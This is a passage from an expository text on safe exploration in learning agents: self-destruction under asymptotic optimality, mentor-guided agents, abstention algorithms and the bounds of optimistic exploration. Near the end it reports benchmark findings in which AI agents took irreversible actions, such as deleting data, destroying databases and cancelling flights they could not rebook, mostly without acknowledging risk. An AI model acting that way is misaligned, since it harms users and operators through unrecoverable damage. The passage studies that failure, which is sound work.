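An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps from any such situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. When the event is the agent's own destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it eventually loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count that loss as incapacitation.

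The proof shows that such an agent must try every plan infinitely often, as long as the occasion keeps arising. Suppose it stopped trying some plan, such as jumping off a cliff, after nine attempts. There is a possible world identical to the real one so far, except that a tenth jump brings maximal reward forever. By never jumping again, the agent would fall permanently short of the optimum in that world, which contradicts its guarantee. If each attempt is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1−ε)^N, as in the calculation for treatment B, and with no limit on the number of attempts it tends to zero.

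The theorem doesn't apply directly to safe-bandit strategies, because they don't aim to be optimal in every computable world. But the lower bound for safe bandits implies that any strategy that does reasonably well on every problem must keep choosing B, though less and less often. If B can end the process, the chance of surviving therefore tends to zero as the run gets longer.

The theorem gives no time scale, so the destruction could lie extremely far in the future. "Inaccessible" also covers harmless cases, such as a fence along the cliff, and Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. Above all, the result is an argument against demanding optimality in every environment, which an agent can do without. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable worlds, weighted by their prior probability,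 may stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the likely loss. It is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

The Mentee agent leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain from watching the mentor is higher. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. The test used a 10 × 10 grid with traps that carried a penalty of 30 per step forever, and a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe by design, so Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken estimate of which actions yield the most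 reward.

### Mentors who are wrong, slow or absent

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error each round has less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000 rounds, so a guarantee of doing "nearly as well" does not make the learner safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. Their theorems also require the mentor to follow one fixed rule from a known class, but a real doctor may treat the same case differently on different days.

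The learner needs the answer before it acts. There is time for this when planning a treatment, but not when a car is half a second from a collision, so the car would have to detect the danger early enough to slow down first.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0 and reveals nothing. The learner can instead use an existing policy that works in familiar situations but may do damage in unfamiliar ones. The damage has no upper limit, but it can't grow faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Most bandit algorithms do act in the first round, because they begin by playing every arm once. Even a cautious algorithm can't guarantee sublinear regret if every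 situation is far from the familiar ones.

The algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops acting there once the evidence shows that acting does harm. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret grows more slowly than T. However, the method depends on inaction being safe, which it isn't for a car in the fast lane or a patient with an untreated infection.

A known safe arm does not replace a mentor if the learner explores by randomizing over arms, as OPB does. Under a limit on average harm, the learner can still choose an unfamiliar arm, which may be fatal.

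Similarity is harder to measure than the theorems suggest. Two spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance in millimetres is misleading. The learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not a full description of what makes cases alike. But that distance must be free of error, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has.

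Tests of AI agents suggest that recognising when to stop is difficult in practice. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, all from spring 2026 or earlier, on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in less than half. How well a model performed the tasks had little to do with how well it held back. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they couldn't rebook it.

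### Where double optimism is defensible

Many harms are reversible, and treating them as catastrophes would waste the mentor's time and leave good options untried. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." A parent lets a child learn by falling off a low wall, but not by falling out of a high window.

Whether an action can be undone often depends as much on its surroundings as on the action itself. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 75% of the unsafe actions by AI agents were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common ones were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. With a tested backup, most of these would have taken an hour's work to repair. Letting an agent learn by trial and error is much more reasonable when the operator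 keeps such a backup.

Double optimism is defensible when the worst result of a play has a known bound and any harm appears soon enough to influence later plays. Online advertising usually meets these conditions, as do simulators, robots that someone can pick up and put back, and drug trials where the harm is temporary nausea. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works similarly inside its trusted region, where it keeps acting until the evidence counts against it. This is acceptable because prior knowledge limits the damage there.

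Optimistic exploration is not defensible for a spacecraft, for surgery, or for a drug that may have an undiscovered fatal side effect. A trial can continue after a death, so the logarithmic bound may still hold for the trial as a whole, but it doesn't protect individual patients. If B killed 1% of those who took it, 537 plays would cause about five deaths. A realised-cost limit like the one Dragazis and Pacchiano use does not solve this, because the learner would have to know in advance how the harm varies.

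A trial could still use both approaches. Doctors would first use earlier studies to exclude every treatment that might plausibly kill, and the doubly optimistic learner would then choose among the rest under a limit on nausea. For a treatment played 537 times, those studies would have to show that the risk of death per play is below about 1 in 10,000 to keep the chance of any death near 5%.
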